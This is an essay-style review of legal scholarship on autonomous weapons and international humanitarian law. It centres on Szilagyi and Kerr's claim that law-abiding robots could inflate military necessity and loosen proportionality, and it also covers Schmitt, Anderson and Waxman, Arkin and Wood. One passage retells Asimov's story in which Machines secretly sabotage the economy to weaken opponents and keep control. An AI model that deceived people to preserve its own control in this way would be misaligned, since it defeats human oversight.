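# Katie Szilagyi and Ian Kerr on whether humanitarian law can regulate autonomous weapons

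## The authors, the weapons and the rules of war at issue

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict or the laws of war, limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The legal scholars Michael Schmitt, Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman hold that existing humanitarian law, suitably applied or adapted, can regulate these weapons. In two papers from the 2010s, the Canadian legal scholars Katie Szilagyi and Ian Kerr argued that even a weapon that obeyed the law could make the law more permissive, because a new weapon changes what armies regard as necessary.

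### Szilagyi, Kerr and their two papers

Szilagyi took a degree in biosystems engineering at the University of Manitoba in 2008 and then went to law school at the University of Ottawa. According to the university's *Katie Szilagyi appointed Assistant Professor of Law at the University of Manitoba*, she began research with Kerr in 2009, her first year there, and studied autonomous weapons, among other subjects, under his guidance. After graduating in 2012, she clerked at Canada's Federal Court of Appeal and practised commercial litigation in Toronto. She returned to Ottawa in 2017 for a doctorate, with Kerr as one of her supervisors. In her thesis, *Artificial Intelligence & the Machine-ation of the Rule of Law* (2022), Szilagyi argues that AI makes the rule of law vulnerable when it transfers power from legal decision-makers to machines. She objects especially to the assumption that machines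 can outperform humans at applying law when it is made without first examining what such performance involves. The thesis covers sentencing software and facial recognition, among other things, but not weapons. It continues a theme from the earlier papers, which deal with the legal judgement of whether to kill. She has taught at the University of Manitoba since 2021 and is now an associate professor there.

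Kerr joined the University of Ottawa's law faculty in 2000 and became Canada Research Chair in Ethics, Law and Technology a year later. He also held appointments in medicine, philosophy and information studies, according to the university's notice of his death in August 2019 (University of Ottawa, 2019). He campaigned for a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons, addressing UN member states in person, and alone wrote some of the strongest statements on the subject.

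One of the joint papers, *Asleep at the Switch* (Kerr and Szilagyi, 2016), is chapter 13 of *Robot Law*, a collection that Kerr edited with Ryan Calo and Michael Froomkin. The chapter's subtitle, "How Killer Robots Become a Force Multiplier of Military Necessity", sums up their argument. In military usage, a force multiplier is something that lets the same force achieve more. The subtitle applies the term to military necessity, which is a legal principle.

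The other paper, Kerr and Szilagyi's *Evitable Conflicts, Inevitable Technologies* (2018), is an article from a symposium on science fiction and international law in the journal *Law, Culture and the Humanities*. "Evitable" means "avoidable". The roboticist Noel Sharkey, a critic of these weapons, had used a form of the word in a title of his own and explained it as an allusion to Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict".

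Although the article's print date is February 2018, it was already in circulation in 2015, before the chapter came out. When the University of Ottawa (2015) announced a panel on killer robots for 5 November of that year, it linked to the article as a recent paper and described *Robot Law* as forthcoming. On SSRN, a repository of scholarly papers, the page for Kerr and Szilagyi's article misprints "Robotic Warfare" in the title as "Robotic Welfare", and the suggested citation repeats the error.

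The public debate Szilagyi and Kerr joined was only a few years old. On 19 November 2012 Human Rights Watch (2012) released a report calling for a pre-emptive ban, and two days later the US Department of Defense issued a directive on autonomy in weapon systems. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that Human Rights Watch coordinates, began work in April 2013. The next month Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial killing, called for national moratoria. That November, according to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, 117 states parties to the Convention on Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, agreed to hold a meeting of experts. The meeting, in May 2014, was the first round of UN talks on the subject.

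### The rules, applied to one attack

Most of the rules at issue appear in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a supplement to the Geneva Conventions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the neutral organisation that promotes humanitarian law, publishes the official text. Its *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010) counted 169 states bound by Protocol I. The United States is not one of them. But Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* notes that distinction, proportionality and military necessity are also rules of customary law, which binds states that are not party to the treaty.

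In an ordinary attack, for example, an artillery officer might learn that an enemy truck carrying shells has stopped beside a row of houses in a village street, and consider firing on it.

Distinction, which Szilagyi and Kerr call discrimination, is the rule that a force may attack only combatants and military objectives, never civilians. Under Article 52 of the Protocol, an object such as the truck is a military objective only if it makes "an effective contribution to military action" and destroying it offers "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. A truck taking shells to a battery clearly meets both conditions, while the same truck carrying flour to the bakery does not. If the officer suspects that enemy soldiers are using one of the houses as a store but is in real doubt, Article 52 requires the officer to presume that they are not.

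It is harder to decide whether the driver may be attacked. Under Article 50, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian, and under Article 51 civilians lose their protection only while they "take a direct part in hostilities". Lawyers still disagree about whether a civilian who drives ammunition towards the front is doing that. Whatever the truck contains, the attack is indiscriminate and unlawful if the officer's artillery scatters too widely for the crew to aim at the truck rather than the street.

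Even if the truck is a lawful target and the crew can hit it, proportionality still governs the harm that the attack may do to the families in the houses. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack that "may be expected to cause" incidental civilian deaths, injuries or property damage that, taken together, "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

The rule allows an attack that kills civilians incidentally, provided the expected harm is not excessive compared with the expected military advantage. A court or investigator must therefore judge the officer by what the officer could expect beforehand, not by the number of deaths afterwards. The treaty gives no unit for weighing lives against advantage and no threshold at which harm becomes excessive. The amount of civilian harm the law permits rises with the value the attacker can properly assign to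 the target. If the truck holds the last shells of a battery that is bombarding a town, the rule permits more harm to the people in the houses than if it is one truck of a hundred.

Military necessity is the underlying principle and the least exact. The ICRC's *Military necessity* defines it as permitting measures that are "actually necessary to accomplish a legitimate military purpose" and that humanitarian law does not otherwise prohibit. The only legitimate purpose in an armed conflict is to weaken the enemy's military capacity. So the officer may destroy the truck, but not the whole street to punish the village for letting it park there.

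Necessity also cannot justify violating a specific prohibition. If the driver climbs out with his hands up, Article 41 protects him, even if killing him would be useful. The late nineteenth-century German doctrine of *Kriegsräson* held that the necessities of war override its rules, but the war crimes trials after 1945 rejected it, and it has had no standing since.

*The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law* acknowledges that "necessary" has no authoritative international definition. It finds agreement only on some basic components: the action must be urgent, needed to achieve a known military purpose, and consistent with humanitarian law. Whether an action is needed depends partly on what else the army could have done, and so on the equipment it has. Szilagyi and Kerr base their argument on this link between necessity and equipment.

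### In, on and out of the loop

In the village street example, a human officer makes all of these judgements. The army could replace the guns with an armed drone that recognises trucks by itself. Writers on autonomous weapons classify such machines by the human's position in the decision "loop", and Human Rights Watch gives the usual three categories.

| Position of the human | What the machine may do | The drone and the truck |
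|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Select targets and deliver force only on a human command | The drone sends a picture of the truck and waits for an order to strike |
| On the loop | Select targets and deliver force while an operator, who can override it, watches | The drone begins its attack unless the operator stops it |
| Out of the loop | Select targets and deliver force with no human input | Someone sends the drone over the district, and it strikes whatever trucks it classes as targets |

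With a human in the loop, the law applies much as it did to the artillery, because a person looks at the particular truck in the particular street and decides whether to attack. With the human out of the loop, whoever launches the drone has to make the judgements in advance, for trucks and streets that nobody has yet seen, or rely on software to produce something equivalent at the time of the attack.

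The on-the-loop category is hard to apply in practice. In 2005 the United States began deploying C-RAM at bases in Iraq to shoot down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. Human Rights Watch cites the military analyst Peter W. Singer, who observed that its operators had about half a second to override it and that few were willing to challenge the machine. This deference is called automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system even when there is evidence that it is wrong. Human Rights Watch therefore counts a weapon as fully autonomous if supervision is so limited that the human might as well be absent.

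A machine can also change category without new hardware. In 2010, South Korea installed a sentry robot, the SGR-1, along its border with North Korea for testing. It could fire only on a human command, but an engineering journal reported that it also had an automatic mode.

Whether autonomous weapons already exist depends on the definition. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2012 that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, and it classed existing machines as precursors, including the Israeli Harpy, which flies to a patrol area, searches for hostile radar signals and destroys the source with an explosive warhead. The Harpy already seems to meet the plainer definition of a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. But it targets radars, which are far easier to distinguish from their surroundings than combatants are.

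### The duty to review a new weapon

An army's lawyers should examine the truck-hunting drone before the army fields it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether its use would, "in some or all circumstances", violate the Protocol or any other international law that binds the state. The ICRC's *Article 36 of Additional Protocol I* reproduces much of the organisation's 2006 guide to these reviews.

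Under the guide, reviewers first check whether a treaty or customary rule prohibits that particular weapon, as existing rules prohibit poison and blinding lasers. No treaty prohibits autonomous weapons as a class, so a reviewer of the drone would next consider, under the general rules, whether its users can direct it at a specific military objective and limit its effects. If no treaty or customary rule covers the weapon, the Martens clause, which dates from 1899, still keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience".

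A reviewer has to consider both a weapon's design and how the army intends to use it. Poison is unlawful in itself, but an accurate missile remains lawful even if a commander fires it into a market, because the violation lies in how it was used. The state need only assess normal or expected use, not foresee every abuse. A weapon can also pass review for one use and fail for another. The drone might be acceptable against columns of vehicles in open desert but not in villages. The reviewers should then attach conditions to their approval, and the army should write those conditions into its rules of engagement.

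This division of labour works well for most weapons. The guide describes several of the general rules as primarily context-dependent, meaning that commanders in the field apply them case by case. The reviewer of an artillery piece can approve the gun and let an officer decide whether to fire it into a village street. The reviewer of a machine with no human in the loop has a much harder task, because no officer will make that decision. The reviewer must judge in advance whether the software, together with limits on where and when commanders may launch the drone, will do what the officer would have done.

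Article 36 does not specify how states should conduct a review, and in 2006 the ICRC knew of only a limited number that had set up procedures. The ICRC argues that the duty applies to every state, whether or not it is party to the Protocol, but some experts regard it as only good practice. The United States is not a party but does conduct reviews. Human Rights Watch describes a US case that shows why the definition of "new" matters. When the military armed the Predator drone with Hellfire missiles, its lawyers reportedly saw no need for another review because the unarmed drone and the missile had each passed one. The ICRC guide, by contrast, calls for a review whenever a modification alters a weapon's function.

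Reviewers assess a weapon under current law. Some states also let them consider how the law is likely to develop, mainly to avoid paying for a weapon that a treaty may soon prohibit. Article 36 does not require them to consider whether the weapon, once in service, will change how officers interpret "necessary" and "excessive".

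## The case that existing humanitarian law is adequate

Lawyers who defend existing humanitarian law accept that some autonomous weapons could be unlawful. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, Schmitt (2013) accepts that some would be illegal from the start and that commanders could misuse the others, but he argues that the present rules already deal with both problems. Schmitt, then chairman of the international law department at the US Naval War College, was replying to Human Rights Watch's 2012 report, which he thought had failed to distinguish the two problems.

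### Unlawful weapons and unlawful uses

Schmitt relies on the distinction that Article 36 reviewers already draw between a weapon that is unlawful in itself and a lawful weapon used unlawfully. In his view, a weapon is unlawful in itself if it causes combatants suffering that serves no military purpose, if its users cannot aim it at a specific military objective, or if they cannot control its effects, as with a contagious disease. He thinks autonomy alone is very unlikely to make a weapon unlawful in itself.

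Most of the dispute concerns aiming. Iraq's Scud missile attacks on cities during the 1990–91 Gulf War were unlawful because the missiles were too inaccurate to hit the military objectives there reliably. But the Scud was not unlawful in itself, because it could hit troops in open desert or a very large base. Schmitt applies the same reasoning to autonomous weapons. He argues that even one that cannot tell a soldier from a civilian could lawfully attack a tank formation in remote desert, or operate from warships on the high seas far from shipping routes, because no civilians would be endangered. Using it on a road with both military and civilian traffic would be unlawful.

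The test still excludes some designs. An anti-personnel machine intended for cities would be unlawful in itself if it could not distinguish civilians from combatants. A machine intended for empty areas would need limits on its range or running time to keep it there. Schmitt makes the argument at greater length in *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher 2013), written with a US Army lawyer. The paper adds that existing law would severely restrict the use of some systems that are not unlawful in themselves.

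The standard also changes with technology. Schmitt notes that many of the bombs dropped from high altitude in the Second World War would count as indiscriminate today, because weapons have become more accurate. In that case better equipment made the law stricter, the opposite of what Szilagyi and Kerr fear.

Schmitt doubts that Article 36 reviews will hold back autonomous weapons as a class, because reviewers generally leave proportionality and precautions to commanders. Most of the protection for civilians must therefore come from the rules on how weapons are used, so he has to explain who applies those rules when no officer looks at the target.

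### Where human judgement enters

Schmitt's answer is that people make the necessary judgements earlier, when they program the machine and when they decide to launch it.

Doubt about a person's status is the hard part of applying distinction. An attacker must hold fire if that doubt would make a reasonable attacker hesitate. Schmitt concedes that turning this rule into an algorithm will be "highly challenging". He suggests software that assigns values to sensor data and calculates how likely it is that a person is a lawful target. Signs that the person is a child would lower the probability, and signs that the person is firing a weapon would raise it. Human operators would set the level of doubt at which the machine holds fire, allowing more doubt on an active battlefield than in a quiet district. If they allowed an unreasonable amount, the attack would be indiscriminate.

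Proportionality requires estimates of the civilian harm and the military advantage expected from an attack. To estimate civilian harm, some armed forces already use a "collateral damage estimate methodology", which accounts for a weapon's precision and blast, the construction of nearby buildings and the probability that civilians are inside. The result determines how senior an officer must approve the attack, and that officer then judges proportionality. Schmitt sees no reason why a machine could not make similar calculations, but he did not expect machines to assess military advantage robustly in the near future.

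He therefore proposes that people set a ceiling on civilian harm in advance. They might decide how much harm destroying a tank generally justifies, set that ceiling very conservatively, and adjust it for the phase of the conflict and the area. The software could then raise the ceiling if the tank was massed with other tanks, or adjust it depending on whether the tank was heading towards or away from the front.

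A commander could set a low ceiling on the civilian harm allowed in destroying an ammunition truck, and the drone would hold fire when the truck was beside a row of occupied houses. But a truck carrying a battery's last shells may justify more harm than one truck of a hundred, and the two may look identical from the air. A fixed ceiling applies the same limit to both, although the law requires a separate judgment for each attack. Setting it low protects civilians but rules out some lawful strikes that a well-informed officer would have ordered. Schmitt replies that the law requires both humans and machines to be reasonable, not perfect.

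Schmitt places most weight on the duty to take precautions. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets and to choose means that minimise civilian harm. Schmitt concludes that the law forbids using an autonomous weapon if one under human control would cause less civilian harm, would be as likely to succeed and would pose no significant risk to its operator. A commander may also have to send a surveillance aircraft to locate the enemy before launching the autonomous weapon. Schmitt admits that the rule has "a fair degree of elasticity", because a commander deciding what is feasible may consider the danger to that aircraft and the need for it elsewhere.

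Schmitt treats military necessity as a principle underlying all of humanitarian law. In his view, states already balanced it against humanity when they wrote the individual rules, so an attack that satisfies those rules faces no further test of necessity. Szilagyi and Kerr, however, locate the danger in military necessity itself.

### Adapting the law as autonomy arrives

Kenneth Anderson of American University and Matthew Waxman of Columbia Law School reach a similar conclusion about legality, but pay more attention to how the weapons will develop. Their *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers* (2012) predicted that lethal autonomous machines would enter the battlefield "one small step at a time". *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013) illustrated the steps with a small armed robot that scouts for snipers. At first a soldier is in the loop, then on the loop. A further version fires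 by itself, but requests permission when expected civilian harm exceeds a certain level.

Each change has a practical reason. An enemy can jam or hack the link between robot and operator, and one remedy is a robot that can work without it. Aircraft and missiles may move too fast for a person to direct the weapons that engage them. Schmitt and Thurnher also point to staffing, citing an estimate that a single Predator drone needs at least fifty-five people to operate it. Meanwhile, civilian industry develops much of the underlying technology for products such as self-driving cars.

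If autonomy arrives in this way, there is no obvious moment at which a new body of law should take over. As C-RAM's half-second override showed, a machine's autonomy may depend less on its design than on whether its operator has the time and training to intervene. Anderson and Waxman also expect responsible armies to begin with the easier cases, such as missile defence and undersea warfare. Early systems could follow hard rules stricter than the law, for example never firing when a person is within a set distance of the target.

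In *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014) propose keeping the existing rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions and adding agreed interpretations, technical standards and procedures. Reisner is a former head of the Israeli military's international law department. The three acknowledge that the weapons create new difficulties, and that in some cases nobody may be able to predict a machine's decision or reconstruct it afterwards.

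| Level | Development | Deployment and use |
|---|---|---|
| International instrument | Guidelines for design, perhaps requiring a human override, a self-neutralising mechanism or minimum sensors | Guidance on what commanders must know and ask before fielding a system |
| National rules | Limits and approval procedures, such as those in the 2012 US directive | National policies on use, published in general terms, and shared best practice |
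| Industry and armed forces | Lawyers working with engineers to turn legal requirements into measurable tests | Operating procedures, training and rules of engagement |

Work would proceed at all three levels at once. Engineers and soldiers would apply standards set at the higher levels and advise the people writing them, since often only they understand the technical problems. States would compare practices informally as they developed actual systems, and the international instrument would largely codify whatever they had come to agree on. It might be a treaty, a new protocol to the Convention on Conventional Weapons, or a manual like the *Tallinn Manual*, an expert guide to the law of cyber warfare that Schmitt edited. In 2013 Anderson and Waxman called the gradual growth of norms a better approach than treaties, but by 2014 they and Reisner thought some international instrument was "probably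 needed eventually".

The plan relies on governments disclosing enough for others to learn from, but Anderson and colleagues accept that many details will have to stay secret. It also has no deadline, so states could field weapons for years before they agreed on how the law applied to those weapons.

Anderson and colleagues differ from Schmitt on the human role, at least in emphasis. Schmitt defends autonomous weapons by pointing to the people who set the thresholds. Anderson and colleagues also expect commanders to go on judging when to deploy a system, but they reject any preference in principle for a human over a machine and judge both by how well they comply with the law.

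They also differ about accountability. Schmitt emphasises individual criminal liability. In his view, an operator who sends a machine that cannot identify civilians into a mixed area commits a war crime, and so does a commander who knowingly allows it. Anderson and Waxman regard prosecuting individuals as only one means of enforcement. They rely more on holding each side in a war responsible for its planning and rules of engagement, and would not give up a real reduction in harm just to ensure that an individual could always be held accountable.

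### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, tried to build some of the legal rules into a machine, with funding from the US Army. His 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* describes an "ethical governor", named after the device that limits the speed of a steam engine. Other software in the robot identifies a target and proposes an attack, and the governor checks the proposal against the rules before the weapon can fire.

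Before the mission, people encode two kinds of constraint. Prohibitions come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and might forbid attacks on a cemetery or hospital. Obligations come from the rules of engagement and the particular mission, and might require the robot to engage enemy vehicles inside a defined area.

Before the robot can fire, the governor converts sensor readings and other information into statements about the target and its surroundings, then checks these against the constraints. It permits an attack only if the attack violates no prohibition and at least one obligation requires it. If the truck-hunting drone found a truck outside its assigned area, the governor would block the attack even though no prohibition protected the truck.

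If an attack passes this check, the governor compares the available weapons and ways of using them, looking for a combination that would destroy the target with the least harm to civilians. If every option would cause more harm than is acceptable for a target of that military importance, it blocks the attack. A human operator can override the result, either to stop an attack or to authorise one the governor has blocked, and takes responsibility for doing so.

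Arkin's laboratory built a prototype and tested it in simulation. In one scenario, based on a 2006 incident in Afghanistan, a simulated drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery and the governor withheld permission to fire. Such a test can show that the software applies its constraints correctly, but it provides little evidence of whether a robot could recognise the cemetery or the fighters in a real war. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin describes the work as "baby-steps" and does not claim that it is ready for the field.

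Arkin argues more broadly that robots could eventually obey humanitarian law better than soldiers do. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can wait when unsure of a target. Its designers can leave out fear and anger, and it may have better sensors and combine information from more sources. In a mixed unit, it could record violations by the soldiers around it. *International Governance of Autonomous Military Robots*, an earlier article that Arkin co-wrote with Marchant, Allenby and others, gives much the same list.

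Arkin and Schmitt both cite the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's computers correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew, under stress, believed it was descending to attack. The case is good evidence that having a human in the loop does not guarantee a sound decision. It is weaker evidence for letting a machine decide alone, because the computers only had to report the aircraft's movement, not judge whether it was hostile.

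Arkin calls for a "restricted, careful and graded introduction" of autonomous weapons, with robots working alongside soldiers in narrow, well-defined situations, and in wars between states before counterinsurgency. He thinks existing humanitarian law appears, at first glance, to cover the use of such weapons. Anderson and colleagues reject a moratorium, but Arkin supports one until the technology meets international standards.

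### Whether proportionality can be coded

The main technical objection to all these proposals concerns proportionality. Better sensors might count the people in a house more accurately, but they cannot provide a common scale for weighing lives against military advantage. Human Rights Watch concluded that no programmer could reproduce the human judgement this requires.

Defenders of existing law concede much of this. Anderson and Waxman call the comparison "apples and oranges" and note that some military lawyers judge a proposed attack by comparing it with earlier ones. A programmer would have to assign values to targets and to categories of people, estimate probabilities, and decide how much certainty to require before the machine fires. In 2013 Anderson and Waxman thought engineers were a long way from having even a basic concept of how to do this for places full of civilians.

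Arkin replies that asserting that such systems are impossible does not prove it, and that he sees "no fundamental scientific barriers" to robots that behave better than humans. In his view, they only have to follow the law better than soldiers do in limited situations, without reproducing the full range of human moral abilities. He considers the soldiers' record dismal. He expects this to take a long time, and names target discrimination and recognizing people who are out of the fight among the unsolved problems.

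That is a fair answer to anyone who demands perfection from machines, but it doesn't help a programmer choose what number to enter for the military value of a truck. The governor needs such a value to determine how much harm is acceptable, and Schmitt's ceiling needs one too. Anderson and Waxman's hard rule avoids the calculation by keeping the machine away from people. In each case, either a human still makes the difficult comparison or the machine never has to. These are workable ways to limit a weapon, but none shows that software can judge proportionality for itself.

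### Distinction as a rule about attacks

Wood (2025) defends this position in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, published in the *Texas National Security Review* in December 2025. Wood returns to Schmitt's separation of weapons from their uses and argues that the principle of distinction mainly governs attacks. Schmitt wrote in 2013 that no fully autonomous weapon had got past the design stage, but Wood uses a broader definition that includes anti-radiation missiles and ships' automatic defence guns. On that definition, armed forces have used autonomous weapons lawfully for decades.

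Wood thinks the task of distinction is often simpler than critics suggest. Many existing systems attack only equipment, so they need only recognise a tank or a radar signal. Against uniformed troops, a machine must identify clothing, which Wood says machines can already do. It also does not need to work out what an enemy is thinking to accept a surrender, because Article 41 protects a person who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", for instance by laying down arms and raising both hands.

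The wounded are harder to recognise. Wood relies on the rule that a court judges attackers by the information reasonably available to them, so the law expects less of a pilot attacking a trench than of an infantryman in it. In conflicts with irregular fighters, recognising who may be attacked is harder still, because a lookout or someone directing mortar fire by telephone may be taking a direct part in hostilities while looking like any other civilian. Wood's cautious solution is to program the machine to treat such people as civilians until it has conclusive evidence that they are taking part.

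The article's most contentious argument uses the example of an enemy command centre in a city. Between five and ten civilians work inside, and Wood supposes that destroying the centre would justify up to twenty civilian deaths. The attacker can drop a guided bomb, which would kill everyone in the building and slightly endanger an office block next door, or send a small armed drone that recognises uniforms well but weapons less well. The drone would kill all the soldiers, and probably three to five civilians because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol.

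Wood argues that the drone does not violate distinction, even though it aims at those civilians individually while the bomb kills them incidentally, because the attacker directs both weapons at the command centre. A machine cannot itself "attack" in the legal sense, because it only carries out a process that a person has started. The drone would cause fewer deaths, so the duty to minimise civilian harm would require the attacker to use it. Autonomous weapons would then sometimes be obligatory, whereas Schmitt claims only that they are often permissible.

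Wood acknowledges that a core part of the legal argument is controversial. It works only if the whole operation counts as one attack on one building. If each burst of fire is a separate attack, the drone is shooting at people it has misclassified, and its user knew that it probably would. Wood also assumes an answer to the question that troubled the programmers by stipulating that the command centre is worth up to twenty civilian lives. Both weapons pass the proportionality test because of that figure.

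## Szilagyi and Kerr's argument that a lawful weapon can loosen the law

In the example, Wood stipulates that the command centre is worth up to twenty civilian lives. In a real war, officers have to make that judgment, and Szilagyi and Kerr argue that autonomous weapons would change how they make it. Szilagyi and Kerr wrote their 2018 article in response to "projects that attempt to build military robots that comport with" humanitarian law, a description that fits Arkin's ethical governor. They argue that such robots could obey the law and still make it more permissive. Schmitt, Anderson and Waxman defend the legal framework that this argument challenges, so Szilagyi and Kerr's dispute with them is best understood as one between positions.

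### From neutral rules to greater force

The argument of the two papers runs in five steps:

1. Humanitarian law claims to be technologically neutral, applying the same rules whatever weapon an army uses.
2. Technologies are not neutral. They carry values of their own and exert a "normative pull" on the people who use them.
3. When a new weapon makes more things possible, commanders come to see more things as necessary.
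4. Commanders' sense of what is necessary affects how they judge proportionality.
5. More destructive force therefore becomes permissible, although states have not changed the rules.

The ICRC considers the law's neutrality toward technology a strength. Its short 2023 paper on cyber operations, *The Principles of Humanity and Necessity*, cites the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, which held that humanitarian law applies to all kinds of weapons, including future ones. States therefore do not have to negotiate a new treaty before the law covers a new weapon.

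Kerr and Szilagyi reply that neutrality is "not a safe presumption". They could accept the court's point that the rules cover every weapon, but they doubt that the rules will keep requiring the same restraint after the weapons change. Schwarz and Renic's *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) raises a related doubt, that the law may not suit autonomous weapons because its frameworks were built around human capacities and limitations. That doubt is about whether a machine can fit the rules, whereas Szilagyi and Kerr's is about how the machine affects the people applying them.

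The second step comes from science and technology studies, a field that examines how technologies and societies shape each other. Kerr and Szilagyi write that the neutral approach disregards the idea that technologies have an "embedded ideology". In the ammunition truck example, an army that has only artillery asks whether destroying the truck is worth the shells and the risk to its gunners. If the army always has armed drones overhead, it may start to expect its officers to destroy the truck instead of treating this as an option, even though nobody has decided to lower the standard.

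The link between necessity and proportionality is the least developed part of the argument. Kerr and Szilagyi write only that robots would multiply military necessity, "thus skewing the proportionality metric". But the proportionality rule in Article 51(5)(b) refers to military advantage and doesn't mention necessity. The most natural way to fill the gap is to assume that an officer who regards an attack as necessary will also rate its advantage highly. Defenders of existing law can hardly object to connecting the two principles, since Schmitt, who is one of them, treats proportionality as the most conspicuous place where the law balances necessity against humanity.

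### Why they suppose that the robots comply

Neither Szilagyi nor Kerr thought autonomous weapons were close to complying with humanitarian law. In *Keep Killer Robots Fictional*, an editorial for the *Ottawa Citizen*, Kerr (2014) wrote that people would first have to establish that robots could distinguish combatants from non-combatants in the moment of conflict, assess whether a particular use of force was proportionate, and understand military operations well enough to judge whether that force was necessary. He thought this was far beyond any robot of the time or the foreseeable future. The joint chapter also warns of catastrophic consequences if robots have full autonomy in complicated, context-dependent situations.

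Szilagyi and Kerr assume for the sake of argument that the weapons comply with the law, so their argument is hard to answer with better engineering. Arkin's governor depends on people to specify how important a target is. If those people start to rate ammunition trucks more highly, a governor that works perfectly will permit more deaths. The defence in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* doesn't answer their argument either, because it is a reply to critics who say that the weapons cannot reliably distinguish lawful targets from protected people.

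### Asimov and the law-abiding robot

The title of Kerr and Szilagyi's article, *Evitable Conflicts, Inevitable Technologies?*, almost certainly echoes the end of Asimov's 1950 story "The Evitable Conflict". In the story, four great Machines run the world economy, and small errors have begun to appear in their work. The Machines are causing the errors on purpose to weaken people who oppose them, because they have concluded that humanity's welfare depends on the Machines staying in control. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin approves, and says that all conflicts are now evitable and only the Machines are inevitable. The article's title turns the same pair of ideas into a question, and Kerr and Szilagyi's chapter argues that the adoption of autonomous weapons is itself "evitable".

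Kerr's editorial explains why the fiction is relevant to lawyers. In the *Politics*, Aristotle imagined automatons doing the work of slaves, and Asimov added the idea that designers could program robots to obey. This was meant to relieve the fear that an artificial being will turn on its maker, which Asimov called the Frankenstein complex. Kerr saw the same reassurance in the claim that engineers can program the laws of war into a weapon. He thought the real danger was that people would voluntarily hand over control to machines and then come to depend on them, not that robots would rise up.

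The story fits the legal argument well because Asimov's Machines never break their basic programming, yet humans still lose control of their affairs. As an illustration, it provides no evidence about what officers would do with real weapons.

### Two ways for civilian harm to rise

Kerr and Szilagyi's military metaphor can describe two different effects. Robots might simply increase the number of lawful attacks. But a skewed proportionality metric suggests that the army accepts more harm in each attack. The example below separates the two effects. Its numbers are invented, and the law supplies no such figures.

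Suppose an army can attack one ammunition truck a night. Its officers expect each attack to kill two civilians and would consider more than three civilian deaths excessive for such a target.

| Situation | Attacks per night | Expected deaths per attack | Most deaths officers accept per attack | Expected deaths per night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before robots | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Robots make more attacks possible | 10 | 2 | 3 | 20 |
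| Officers value each truck more highly | 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

When robots make ten attacks a night possible, expected deaths rise from two to twenty. Every attack still passes the old test, so the law has not become looser. Greater precision could offset the increase, but the nightly total would fall below two only if robots cut expected deaths to below 0.2 per attack.

In this example, a lawyer who judged the campaign as a whole would catch the problem only if the later trucks mattered less than the first, because twenty deaths for ten trucks is the same ratio as two deaths for one. A commentator quoted in JUSTICE, a law journal, describes the choice between assessing each bombing, a whole operation or the entire war, and expects attacking states to prefer the larger scale.

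In the last row, the army makes only one attack and fewer people die than in the row above, but officers now accept an attack they would previously have rejected as excessive. The standard has changed, at least as officers apply it. If both effects occurred together, the army would make ten attacks with five expected deaths in each, or fifty expected deaths a night.

Officers may rightly put a higher value on destroying a truck when it carries a battery's last shells, because the advantage is greater. The law loosens only if they put a higher value on the same truck in the same circumstances, because they have grown used to destroying trucks or have built their plans around doing so. Robots could make it hard for an investigator to tell a real increase in advantage from a habit of overrating it. Destroying ten trucks in one night, for example, might silence a battery that would have survived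 the loss of one, in which case each attack may contribute to a larger result than before.

### Perceived need and legal necessity

Szilagyi and Kerr write about what commanders perceive as "necessary", and they put the word in quotation marks. Kerr's editorial refers to "perceived military needs". A military lawyer will reply that perceived need has no legal force. A commander's mistaken belief that an attack is necessary does not make it lawful.

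Schmitt (2010), in *Military Necessity and Humanity in International Humanitarian Law*, had already set out the law behind this reply. The Lieber Code, which bound Union forces in the American Civil War, limited military necessity to measures that were both indispensable for winning and lawful. In the *Hostage Case* of 1948, one of the trials that ended *Kriegsräson*, an American tribunal rejected necessity as an excuse for the reprisal killing of civilians under occupation.

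Schmitt tests the principle on a hard case. A special forces unit behind enemy lines captures a soldier. It cannot take him along, and he will raise the alarm if released. The law forbids killing him, even though the unit could have shot him on sight before the capture and killing him now may look like the logical solution. The unit therefore has to abandon the mission or tie him up in a way that lets him eventually escape. Schmitt admits that this result may seem irrational, but only states can change the balance they wrote into the rule.

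A broad version of Szilagyi and Kerr's claim fails. Killing prisoners and attacking civilians remain unlawful no matter how useful robots make them, because these prohibitions contain no term whose meaning can expand with military need.

Proportionality does contain such a term, "excessive". The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, citing the ICRC's commentary, explains that the rule is meant to make armed forces work out the limit in each situation. An officer who overrates a truck therefore errs in making the judgment the rule requires, rather than claiming an exception to the rule.

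A fixed limit on civilian harm would prevent much of this. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol suggests one when it states that incidental losses "should never be extensive". Schmitt says the statement has no basis in practice or law, and points out that the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court makes an attack that causes incidental harm a crime only if the harm is "clearly" excessive. He is probably right about the current law, but his reading leaves the rule open to the kind of drift that Szilagyi and Kerr describe.

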